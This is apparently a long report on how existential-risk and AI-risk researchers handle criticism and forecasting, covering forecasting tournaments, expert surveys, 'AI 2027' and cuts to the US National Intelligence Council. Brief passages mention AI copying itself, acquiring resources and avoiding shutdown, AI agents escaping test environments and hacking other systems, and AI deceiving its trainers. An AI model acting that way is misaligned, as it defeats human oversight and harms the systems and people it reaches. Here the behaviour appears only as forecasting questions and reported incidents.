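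The argument is sound for acts that one person can take and nobody can undo, but it is a poor reason to hold back criticism, because other people can answer a bad critique. Still, researchers used to asking colleagues whether a paper is too dangerous to publish may start to ask the same about a paper that is merely unwelcome.

### "Democratising Risk"

Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk criticized their whole field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that it relied too much on what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which values the future mainly for the enormous number of people who could live in it if technology keeps advancing.

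Someone who holds this view may accept extreme measures to prevent extinction, because so much is at stake. Cremer and Kemp thought this made the approach easy for governments to misuse, and they considered its categories of risk arbitrary. They wanted researchers to separate the question of how likely extinction is from the question of what kind of future is desirable, and to use newer methods of risk assessment. They also wanted people with other backgrounds to join the field, and the public to have more say over its policy recommendations.

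The separation would be useful even to someone who rejects the rest of the critique. It would let skeptics of utopian futures and enthusiasts for them debate the probability of a pandemic without first agreeing on what humanity should become.

Cremer and Kemp's other major concern was money. They thought that depending on so few donors, and on one approach, was too risky. By their count in December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on potential risks from AI, $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million to other projects on global catastrophes. It had given FHI more than $14 million.

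When the paper came out, Cremer and Kemp said they had written 28 versions and shown it to more than 20 reviewers. They had chosen about half of the reviewers because they expected them to be skeptical. By their account, many reviewers disagreed politely and improved the paper, but others accused them of bad intentions. They said some people assured them that the community welcomed criticism and then tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether that fear was justified. They also said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

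The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, said that their account pained him, and he offered to help fund other detailed critiques. Aaron Gertler, who had spent three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism and had heard many private conversations among leaders and large funders, replied that any fears about funding were unwarranted. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy could not cut off money that it wasn't giving.

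Gertler may have been right about the funders, but a mistaken fear can still keep people quiet. A researcher with no grant to lose may still hope to get one, or to move to a center that has one. Any suppressed papers would also be invisible, so the scarcity of known examples doesn't show that there are few. But only Cremer and Kemp have described these exchanges publicly in detail, and the reviewers they criticized are anonymous. An anonymous survey of whether and why researchers had dropped critical papers would be better evidence than either side has offered.

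Cremer also proposed lasting changes, including protection for whistleblowers and more openness about how leaders make funding decisions. In January 2023 she wrote in Vox that she had taken such ideas to leaders of the movement, with little result. Sandberg's final report on FHI does not mention *Democratising Risk*, although one of the institute's researchers co-wrote the paper.

### Paying for criticism

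A prize gives critics a reason to come forward and shows that a funder won't automatically punish them. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced a prize with unusually strict terms. It published its own probabilities, including a 20% chance that AI would match humans at nearly all work by 2043 and a 15% chance that, if anyone built such an AI by 2070, people would lose control of it with catastrophic results. It offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that moved these probabilities past thresholds it had set in advance. FTX collapsed in November, before the fund could award the main prizes.

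Open Philanthropy asked nearly the same questions in its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest. A panel of its employees judged the essays by how much they informed the panel's thinking and divided $225,000 among six winners. One of the two top prizes went to three economists who argued that financial markets did not expect AI to transform the economy soon. They reasoned that if investors expected either enormous growth or extinction within 30 years, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates would be higher. The other top prize went to Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, who disputed a popular analogy between human evolution and a sudden loss of control over AI. One runner-up argued that the chance of an AI deceiving its trainers about its goals was below 1% by default.

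Most of the winning essays gave reasons to be less worried or to expect slower progress, so the judges were willing to reward people who disagreed with the field. But they cautioned that they did not endorse every argument in those essays and had sometimes liked an essay for arguing clearly for a conclusion they rejected. They announced no new estimate for either question, and Open Philanthropy continued to spend heavily on AI risk.

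The judges may have considered the essays even if their probabilities barely moved, because good arguments can reasonably leave a probability about where it was, but outsiders can't tell. The Future Fund's design would have let outsiders check, since everyone knew its starting probabilities and how far an essay had to move them. Open Philanthropy could have done something similar by publishing each judge's probabilities from before and after reading the essays.

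Contests are also a poor way to hear from critics who reject the question being asked. If someone thinks that AI is already harming people and that guessing when superintelligence will arrive is a distraction, they have little to submit to a contest about that date.

### Is a close-knit field a problem?

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues' 2024 study, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined the AI safety community's online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They concluded that the community's efforts to recruit people and produce knowledge reinforce each other. A student might learn about AI risk on a forum, get career advice from people who post there, enter a contest judged by a funder they admire, and then take a job that the same funder supports.

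Ahmed and colleagues usefully describe how a shared view can spread, but their description isn't evidence that the view is wrong. Medical schools also recruit students, teach them a common body of knowledge and help them find jobs. The study covered one community in depth and did not compare it with other young fields, so it is hard to say whether AI safety is unusually closed.

There is also a good case for close-knit groups, at least when a field is new. Karnofsky found that most AI researchers had not considered the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI and FHI might have dropped the subject if they had waited for those researchers' approval. Colleagues who share a few assumptions can also work out the details without repeatedly defending the basics.

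In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer models of scientific communities to show that scientists who all see each other's results can abandon a good idea too soon, because a run of unlucky results discourages everyone at once. If they communicate less, someone is more likely to keep testing the idea.

A simplified example shows both the benefit and the cost. Three groups each test a new method on 10 problems, and they consider it worth keeping if it works on at least half. They can either decide separately or pool their 30 results and decide together:

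| | Method really works 60% of the time | Method really works 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Groups decide separately: chance that at least one keeps the method | 99.5% | 75% |
| Groups pool results: chance that they keep the method | 90% | 18% |

Separate groups almost never lose a good method, but they usually keep a bad one too. Later researchers also found that the benefit of limiting communication in Zollman's models depends on the problem being hard. When the evidence is clear, scientists do better by sharing everything.

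The separation has to be between groups, because a single close-knit group whose members all read the same forum can settle on a mistake as quickly as the pooled scientists in the table. The argument therefore supports having several small groups with different assumptions and different funders. It does little to defend a field in which most groups share both, which was part of Cremer and Kemp's complaint.

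### A proposed code for AI safety research

Independent checks would make a close-knit field less likely to accept its own mistakes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code with eight principles. Researchers would release their data and methods unless doing so was dangerous, and they would report failures as well as successes. They would have at least one independent team try to break any major safety claim. They would also publish critical reviews alongside their papers and keep an up-to-date list of what they don't know.

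In a pilot study, Navaie examined 10 papers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values. Nine discussed their limitations, but none of the 10 cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite such checks could plausibly be as high as 28%. Navaie judged all the papers himself, and a larger study with a second judge is in progress.

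The result probably makes the field look worse than it is. A new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own main finding, because other researchers usually start replicating it only after it appears. A better test would be to look for attempts to replicate papers that are three or four years old.

In a separate test, Navaie had eight papers graded against the code, and the graders mostly agreed with each other. This shows that people can apply the code consistently, but not that papers with high grades are more likely to be right. The code also recommends devil's advocates, although Nemeth's experiments suggest that sincere critics broaden people's thinking more.

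One of its principles is that researchers should put numbers on their uncertainty, update them as evidence arrives and report how well calibrated they have been. This principle would be especially useful to existential-risk centers. The papers in Navaie's test scored close to zero on it.

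## How have forecasts about existential risk and AI fared?

Existential-risk centers rarely publish their own calibration, but other researchers have begun to score forecasts about the dangers these centers study. In the largest such study, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on near-term questions, and both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. Their accuracy was unrelated to how likely they thought human extinction was. The centers and people close to them have a mixed record as forecasters, having expected some technologies far too early and others decades too late.

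### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, most of them specialists in AI, biological threats, nuclear war or climate change. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that about 500 people had applied and that the experts were a convenience sample (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

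The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged the two kinds of team, and the participants debated and revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and revised once more.

Every participant estimated the main long-run risks and answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions. "Extinction" included any fall in the world's population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

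The institute set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. It could not do this for extinction, since nobody would collect the prize. On those questions, participants gave their own estimates without payment, then earned rewards for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. There were also prizes for persuasive explanations. The median estimates for 2100 were:

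| Risk by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The two groups agreed on the risk from asteroids and similar dangers, which have left a geological record. This is some evidence that the experts did not exaggerate every small probability. But people who gave high estimates for one man-made risk tended to give high estimates for the others. That could reflect a real connection between the risks, such as AI making biological weapons easier to build, or it could reflect a general feeling that the world is fragile.

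Four months of debate changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest in their peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits this explanation.

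The format probably didn't help. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages. The number format may not explain the whole difference, because the two versions may also have given people different examples to compare with. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and would presumably be less affected, but even an effect a hundredth as large would far exceed the sixfold gap between the two groups.

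### The first 38 results

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
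| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The olympiad result favors the experts' forecast by a factor of 3.7. All four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. Treating them as independent would give a combined factor of about 65 in the experts' favor, which is too high.

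Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 tons and experts 600,000. Raising every forecast of technological progress would have made their AI forecasts more accurate but their climate forecasts less accurate.

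Across all questions, the two groups were nearly equal in accuracy, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual could not beat a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still showed no advantage over the formula.

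Near-term accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk. A survey after the tournament suggests that the superforecasters' miss on AI should still raise their low estimate of AI risk somewhat, but not enough to close the gap with the experts. The median superforecaster who responded had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. Asked to assume that AI could cheaply replace human labor by 2070, the superforecasters put extinction at 1%, while the experts went from 2% to 6%. The wording of the two questions differed slightly, but most of the disagreement seems to be about what advanced AI would do rather than when it will arrive.

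Forecasters in other contests have made similar errors about AI. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI test scores. The forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be about 13% a year later, and it was about 50%. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters continued to underestimate progress despite feedback.

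Forecasters sometimes err in the other direction. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the forecasts for 2025 were too high on one test, though perhaps only by chance. The report also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on near-term tests. Scores on those tests may therefore help in judging forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, even if they are of little use for judging forecasts of extinction.

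### Scoring people on what others will say

The tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends dividing accurate forecasters into two teams and paying each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. The hope is that forecasters will decide that the best way to predict the median of a careful team is to work out the right answer.

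That is not guaranteed. The paper imagines Anna, Bob and Charlie predicting deaths from pandemics over the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. They can win by all doing serious research and saying 500 million, but also by all saying zero without doing any. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, and that all serious research will lead to the same number, they have to do it too to win. The method relies on participants believing that the others are diligent and unbiased.

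In the paper's first test, 1,284 people forecast things like temperatures and oil prices a few weeks ahead. Rewarding them for matching superforecasters' predictions worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy, though slightly less well on a measure that used each person's full range of estimates.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, reports that the 20% of superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%. The top 20% of AI experts by the same measure, only five people, put it at 0.24%. Both figures are far below the medians for the full groups.

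But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters' opinions, and they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' opinions. As Hadshar points out, superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may have already known each other's opinions.

The method can also reward conformity. In the paper's model, people care about being right (with weight $\alpha$) and about the prize for matching others (with weight $\pi$). Their best answer is

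$$\text{reported forecast} = \frac{\alpha \times \text{own estimate} + \pi \times \text{expected forecast of others}}{\alpha + \pi}$$

If a participant believes a risk is 10%, expects the others to say 1%, and gives the prize nine times as much weight as the truth, she will report 1.9%. The method works in the model because participants assume that the others have unbiased evidence, and so expect them to give the same estimate as their own. Someone who has noticed a danger before anyone else would expect the others to give a lower one.

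The olympiad question shows how scoring people on their predictions of superforecasters' answers could go wrong. A participant in 2022 who correctly expected AI to reach gold-medal level by 2025 would have scored badly unless she had guessed that superforecasters considered it very unlikely. The tournament reduced this problem by separately asking for people's own beliefs, which its main results use. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a report published by FHI, had advised treating such scores "warily" and trusting them only if they prove useful, for example by predicting real outcomes. Nobody has been able to show that they are useful for questions about extinction.

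### Pairing skeptics with worriers

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a more intensive debate about AI. It recruited 11 people who were worried about an existential catastrophe caused by AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and people in effective altruism recommended the worried participants, all of whom were experts. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

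At the start of the debate, the median skeptic put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worrier put it at 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The debate caused little of even this small change. Of the six worriers who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Forecasting Research Institute staff found that each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

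The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics thought this had about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The worriers would be somewhat reassured if it did not happen.

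The worriers also chose questions about AI safety research and about a war lasting at least a year between two major powers, which might speed up a race to build AI. The skeptics were more interested in new lethal technologies and in AI systems that caused harm while seeking power. Neither group expected to change its mind much based on AI's economic effects or progress on most ordinary abilities.

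Even the METR question would close only about 5% of the gap in expectation, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The groups' broader views explain why. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worriers started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. Both groups thought AI would very likely surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for skeptics, 88% for worriers). But the median worrier expected AI to replace humanity as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

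AI has improved quickly since then, but by the participants' own account that should not have changed their views much. No war of the kind they described had begun by December 2026. The METR question is closer to being met. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Escaping a test is only part of what the question describes, and an independent body would have to conclude that an AI could do the rest too. The skeptics would still have reason to reconsider their 1% estimate, since these incidents are the sort of demonstration they said they wanted.

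### Forecasts from the centers and their circle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, has made some of the field's best-known predictions. In the 2022 post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who had worked at FHI, argued that people were giving them too much weight. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI more capable than people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that a small group might suddenly leap ahead without much computing power, and Garfinkel thought he was too confident about this. The most capable AI systems have needed enormous amounts of computing power.

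Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast and had long ago disowned everything he wrote before 2002. They also said Garfinkel had picked the failures and left out the successes, most importantly that Yudkowsky had taken advanced AI seriously long before most researchers did. Garfinkel acknowledged that he was focusing on the negative side of the record.

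Yudkowsky's early dates were clearly wrong, but he gave them more than twenty years ago, so they are weak evidence about his judgment now. The point about the 2008 debate is harder to dismiss, because by then he was making many of the arguments he still makes. His forecast about the mathematics olympiad, which was at least twice as high as Paul Christiano's, counts in his favor. Scoring him fairly would require a complete list of his dated predictions, and in recent years he has mostly declined to give dates.

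FHI surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks that it held in 2008. The median participant estimated a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5% from superintelligent AI. Participants also gave a 60% chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people by 2100. If COVID-19 had a natural origin, this happened within 12 years. A stronger reason to think 60% was too low is that three influenza pandemics in the twentieth century had each killed about a million people or more. At that rate, the chance of at least one more by 2100 was about 94%. Participants apparently gave too little weight to this base rate, although natural pandemics were the only risk on the list with a good one.

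In 2012 and 2013, an FHI researcher and a colleague asked several groups of AI experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. No such machine existed by 2022, as the experts had thought likely, and the other two dates have not yet passed.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run larger surveys of people who published at leading AI conferences. They estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people:

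| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The median forecast for when machines could do every task barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT. The forecast also depends heavily on the question asked. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median date was 2047 when respondents were asked about every task, but 2116 when they were asked about every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

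The first survey also asked about specific achievements. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) noted that many of the expected dates fell within the next decade, which is now over, and would test the experts' reliability. The experts expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT could do this in 2022. They expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but no robot could by then. Their median date for AI to prove theorems fit for the best mathematics journals was around 2060. AI was proving major theorems by 2026, although the question also required it to choose the theorems itself. Like the participants in the 2022 tournament, the experts were wrong in both directions.

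### "AI 2027" and its authors' own grades

The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might take over programming, speed up AI research and become far more intelligent than people by the end of 2027. A scenario this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, but readers can check its many dated predictions against events.

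The project reviewed its own predictions in mid-2026. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) concluded that AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario. The prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind was roughly right, but others were wrong. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the leading American companies had not secured their systems as well as the scenario described. AI had also not become as prominent a public issue as predicted, at least according to the survey the project had chosen to measure this.

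Few groups examine their own predictions this openly, but the percentage warrants some caution. The project chose the measures and how to combine them, and it removed some older predictions from the latest grading. Most of the scenario's early steps were also less surprising than its later ones. If AI progresses at 75% of the predicted speed through 2026, it may or may not go on to transform research in the way that makes the scenario frightening.

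The group has also changed its forecasts. When it published "AI 2027", one of its models gave a median date of December 2028 for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, distrusted the model and preferred 2030, which he now considers closer to the truth. The 2026 update concerns a slightly easier milestone, an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to code. One of its methods assumes that the gain in programmers' speed from using AI doubles at a steady rate:

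$$\text{months remaining} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\frac{\text{final speedup}-1}{\text{current speedup}-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to a speedup of 20 times. The current speedup makes a large difference to the result:

| Current speedup | Basis | Months until the milestone |
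|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | Low end of a METR study | 44 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 |
| 4 times | Survey of Anthropic employees | 13 |

METR thought its study understated the speedup, and employees of an AI company may well overstate it. Counting from mid-2026, the three figures imply dates from the second half of 2027 to early 2030. Kokotajlo was struck by how closely his three methods of forecasting the milestone agreed, but he had estimated the inputs for all of them. The group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming its existing views.

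The update also clarified that the dates assume AI develops as fast as technically possible, without a slowdown imposed by governments. This assumption makes the forecasts more useful for deciding whether to slow down, but harder to score, because if the milestone comes late, people can argue about how much of the delay policy caused.

### A panel that keeps asking

Repeating a survey with the same people makes it harder for anyone to forget what they used to think. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a three-year series of monthly surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In an early survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. This outcome is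 consistent with the experts' forecast, but it came about 14 years before the deadline.

Another forecast was nearly reached while the survey was still open. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel estimated the longest software task, measured by how long it would take a human expert, that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR announced a result of 3.1 hours.

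The panelists have been raising their expectations of AI, superforecasters more than experts. They rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AI can outperform skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

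In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had said 12% without any assumption about speed. The lower figures don't necessarily mean experts have become less worried, because the institute recruited a different group. Superforecasters were slightly more likely than experts to expect a smaller disaster that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050 (70% against 62%).

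The panel's experience also shows that outside criticism can work quickly. One question asked what share of panelists would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress, and the first report treated the answers as probabilities. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers raised the problem, a critic called titotal explained it in detail, and the institute corrected its report.

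### Could AI forecasters serve as an outside check?

Human panels are slow and expensive, and the people who know most about a risk often know each other. AI systems can answer thousands of questions at little cost and without social pressure from colleagues. Until recently, they were clearly less accurate than professional forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports comparisons by the forecasting site Metaculus in which professionals led the AI systems by 11 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points, a statistical tie.

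This evidence is stronger than that behind most earlier claims that AI had caught up. Many of those claims came from asking AI systems about events that had already happened, so information about the outcome could have leaked into their training or search results. Other comparisons set a single AI against the median of a crowd, which favors the humans because medians are usually more accurate than individuals. A reader made this complaint about the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed reports that AI would soon beat superforecasters and recommended combining the forecasts of both.

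For an institute that wants to check its judgment against an AI's, it matters more that the AI makes different mistakes than that it is equally accurate. If their typical errors are the same size and have a correlation of 0.2, averaging the two forecasts cuts the average squared error by 40%. If the correlation is 0.9 instead, the cut is only 5%. AI systems learn from the same papers, news and published forecasts that the institute's staff read, so the correlation may be high, particularly on a subject with a small literature. An institute can measure the correlation on questions that have already resolved.

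The tie was also on questions about events between May and August 2026. AI forecasters face the same lack of outcomes on extinction as everyone else, and may repeat the best-known human estimates. The companies that train these systems also have an interest in the answers to questions about AI risk.

Within those limits, AI forecasts could be useful. An institute could record an AI's forecasts on the institute's near-term indicators before its staff make their own, then ask the staff to explain any large gaps. Publishing the AI's reasoning alongside its numbers, as Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does, would let outsiders see whether the reasoning contained anything new or repeated a familiar argument. An institute could also ask an AI the same extinction question a hundred times, in percentages and in odds. If the answers differed by a factor of a thousand,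 the institute should not use them to check its own estimate.

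## What happens when a host, funder or government turns against the unit?

An institute can learn from its long-range forecasts only if somebody keeps them until they can be checked, including the ones that powerful people dislike. Many institutes don't last that long. The US National Intelligence Council lost its long-range forecasting group in 2025 and many of its senior staff in 2026. Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, although the law that created the office stayed in force. Many existential-risk centers are still open but depend on one foundation for much of their money.

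An institute with a 5% chance of closing each year has a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of still existing when its first twenty-year forecasts can be scored. Outsiders can score them instead, as Albright did for Kahn and Wiener's list, but they need the original wording and probabilities. If units are more likely to close after an unwelcome forecast, anyone who later scores the surviving units' forecasts will mostly see ones that people in power could tolerate.

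### The National Intelligence Council

The council belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, so the director can remove its leaders. It borrows most of its staff from the CIA and other agencies, which can refuse to lend them.

In February 2025 the council concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the U.S. activities of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. This contradicted President Trump's reason for invoking the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law, to deport alleged gang members without due process. The assessment leaked in March. Axios' *Gabbard tightens grip on intel assessments after Venezuela clash* (2025) cites a New York Times report that in April Joe Kent, chief of staff to the director, Tulsi Gabbard, asked for "some rewriting" so that nobody could use the document against her or the president.

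Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* recounts that the new version had softer language but the same conclusion. The government released it in early May under the Freedom of Information Act. Within days Gabbard fired the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. PBS described Collins as one of the government's top authorities on East Asia and Langan-Riekhof as an expert on the Middle East.

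Gabbard's office gave different reasons at different times. In May her deputy chief of staff called the two "Biden holdovers" who had politicized intelligence. In August the office said she had removed former council leaders for leaking classified information. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, argued that without evidence to justify the firings, analysts could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

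If analysts do conclude this, the findings a government prefers also become less informative, even to the government itself. Suppose the council reports a link between a government and a gang in 90% of cases where one exists and 10% of cases where none does. A reader who initially thought a link was as likely as not should then be 90% sure of any link it reports. Now suppose fear leads the council to report a link in half of the cases where it would otherwise have reported none. It would then report a link in 95% of cases where one exists and 55% of cases where none does, and the same reader should be only 63% sure.

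Just Security also suggests watching whether analysts stop dissenting in footnotes and going to the ombudsman. Fewer dissents could mean that the agencies agree more, or that fewer people dare to object.

### The unpublished forecast

In August 2025 Gabbard abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the *Global Trends* reports, and the External Research Council, a group of outside advisers. She also withheld the *Global Trends* edition that the Strategic Futures Group had drafted. ODNI accused both groups of "injecting partisan priorities into intelligence products". It described the outside advisers as partisans whom the council's previous leaders had recruited in late 2024. It also accused the draft's writers of breaking professional analytic standards to push partisan aims that conflicted with the president's national security priorities.

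The standards require analysts to be independent of political considerations, so a forecast can conflict with a president's priorities without breaking them. The draft may have broken them in some other way, but outsiders can't check because it remains unpublished. The director's office could have asked its annual reviewers to grade the draft, then published it with their grades. The complaint about the outside advisers would also be reasonable if it were true, because Team B showed how much a report's conclusions can depend on which outsiders are chosen.

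Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, denied that the reports had ever pursued a political agenda and called the attack on their writers "basically offensive and wrong", according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Other former officials thought the real problem was that the report's warnings about climate change got in the way of the administration's support for fossil fuels. In QOSHE's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, former intelligence officer Paul Pillar credits earlier editions with identifying the possibility of global pandemics and increased migration.

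The group wrote the draft under the administration Sullivan had worked for, so he wasn't neutral either. Publishing the draft would have let readers judge the accusation now and check the forecasts in 15 or 20 years.

As part of the same reorganization, ODNI told the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which had paid for the forecasting tournaments of the 2010s, to invest in solutions to near-term problems rather than in "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant". The tournaments produced some of the best evidence that training improves calibration, but they took years, so a similar project might now struggle to get funding.

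### Three directors in 2026

The council continued to produce unwelcome findings after the firings, so fear had evidently not silenced it completely. In March 2026 the Washington Post revealed an assessment that even a large-scale American attack would probably not bring down Iran's government. Griffin notes in *Estimating the estimators* that the administration declined to say whether anyone had briefed Trump on the assessment before he ordered the attack.

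The cuts of 2026 went deeper. Gabbard left in June, after her husband became ill, and Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence experience, the acting director. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026), about 20 people left the council or lost their posts there, including senior officers responsible for Russia, China and Europe. Will Ruger, who effectively led the council, went on administrative leave. Curlee and Feinberg wrote in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (2026) that Pulte had dismissed at least 21 of the council's career staff and "all but" liquidated it.

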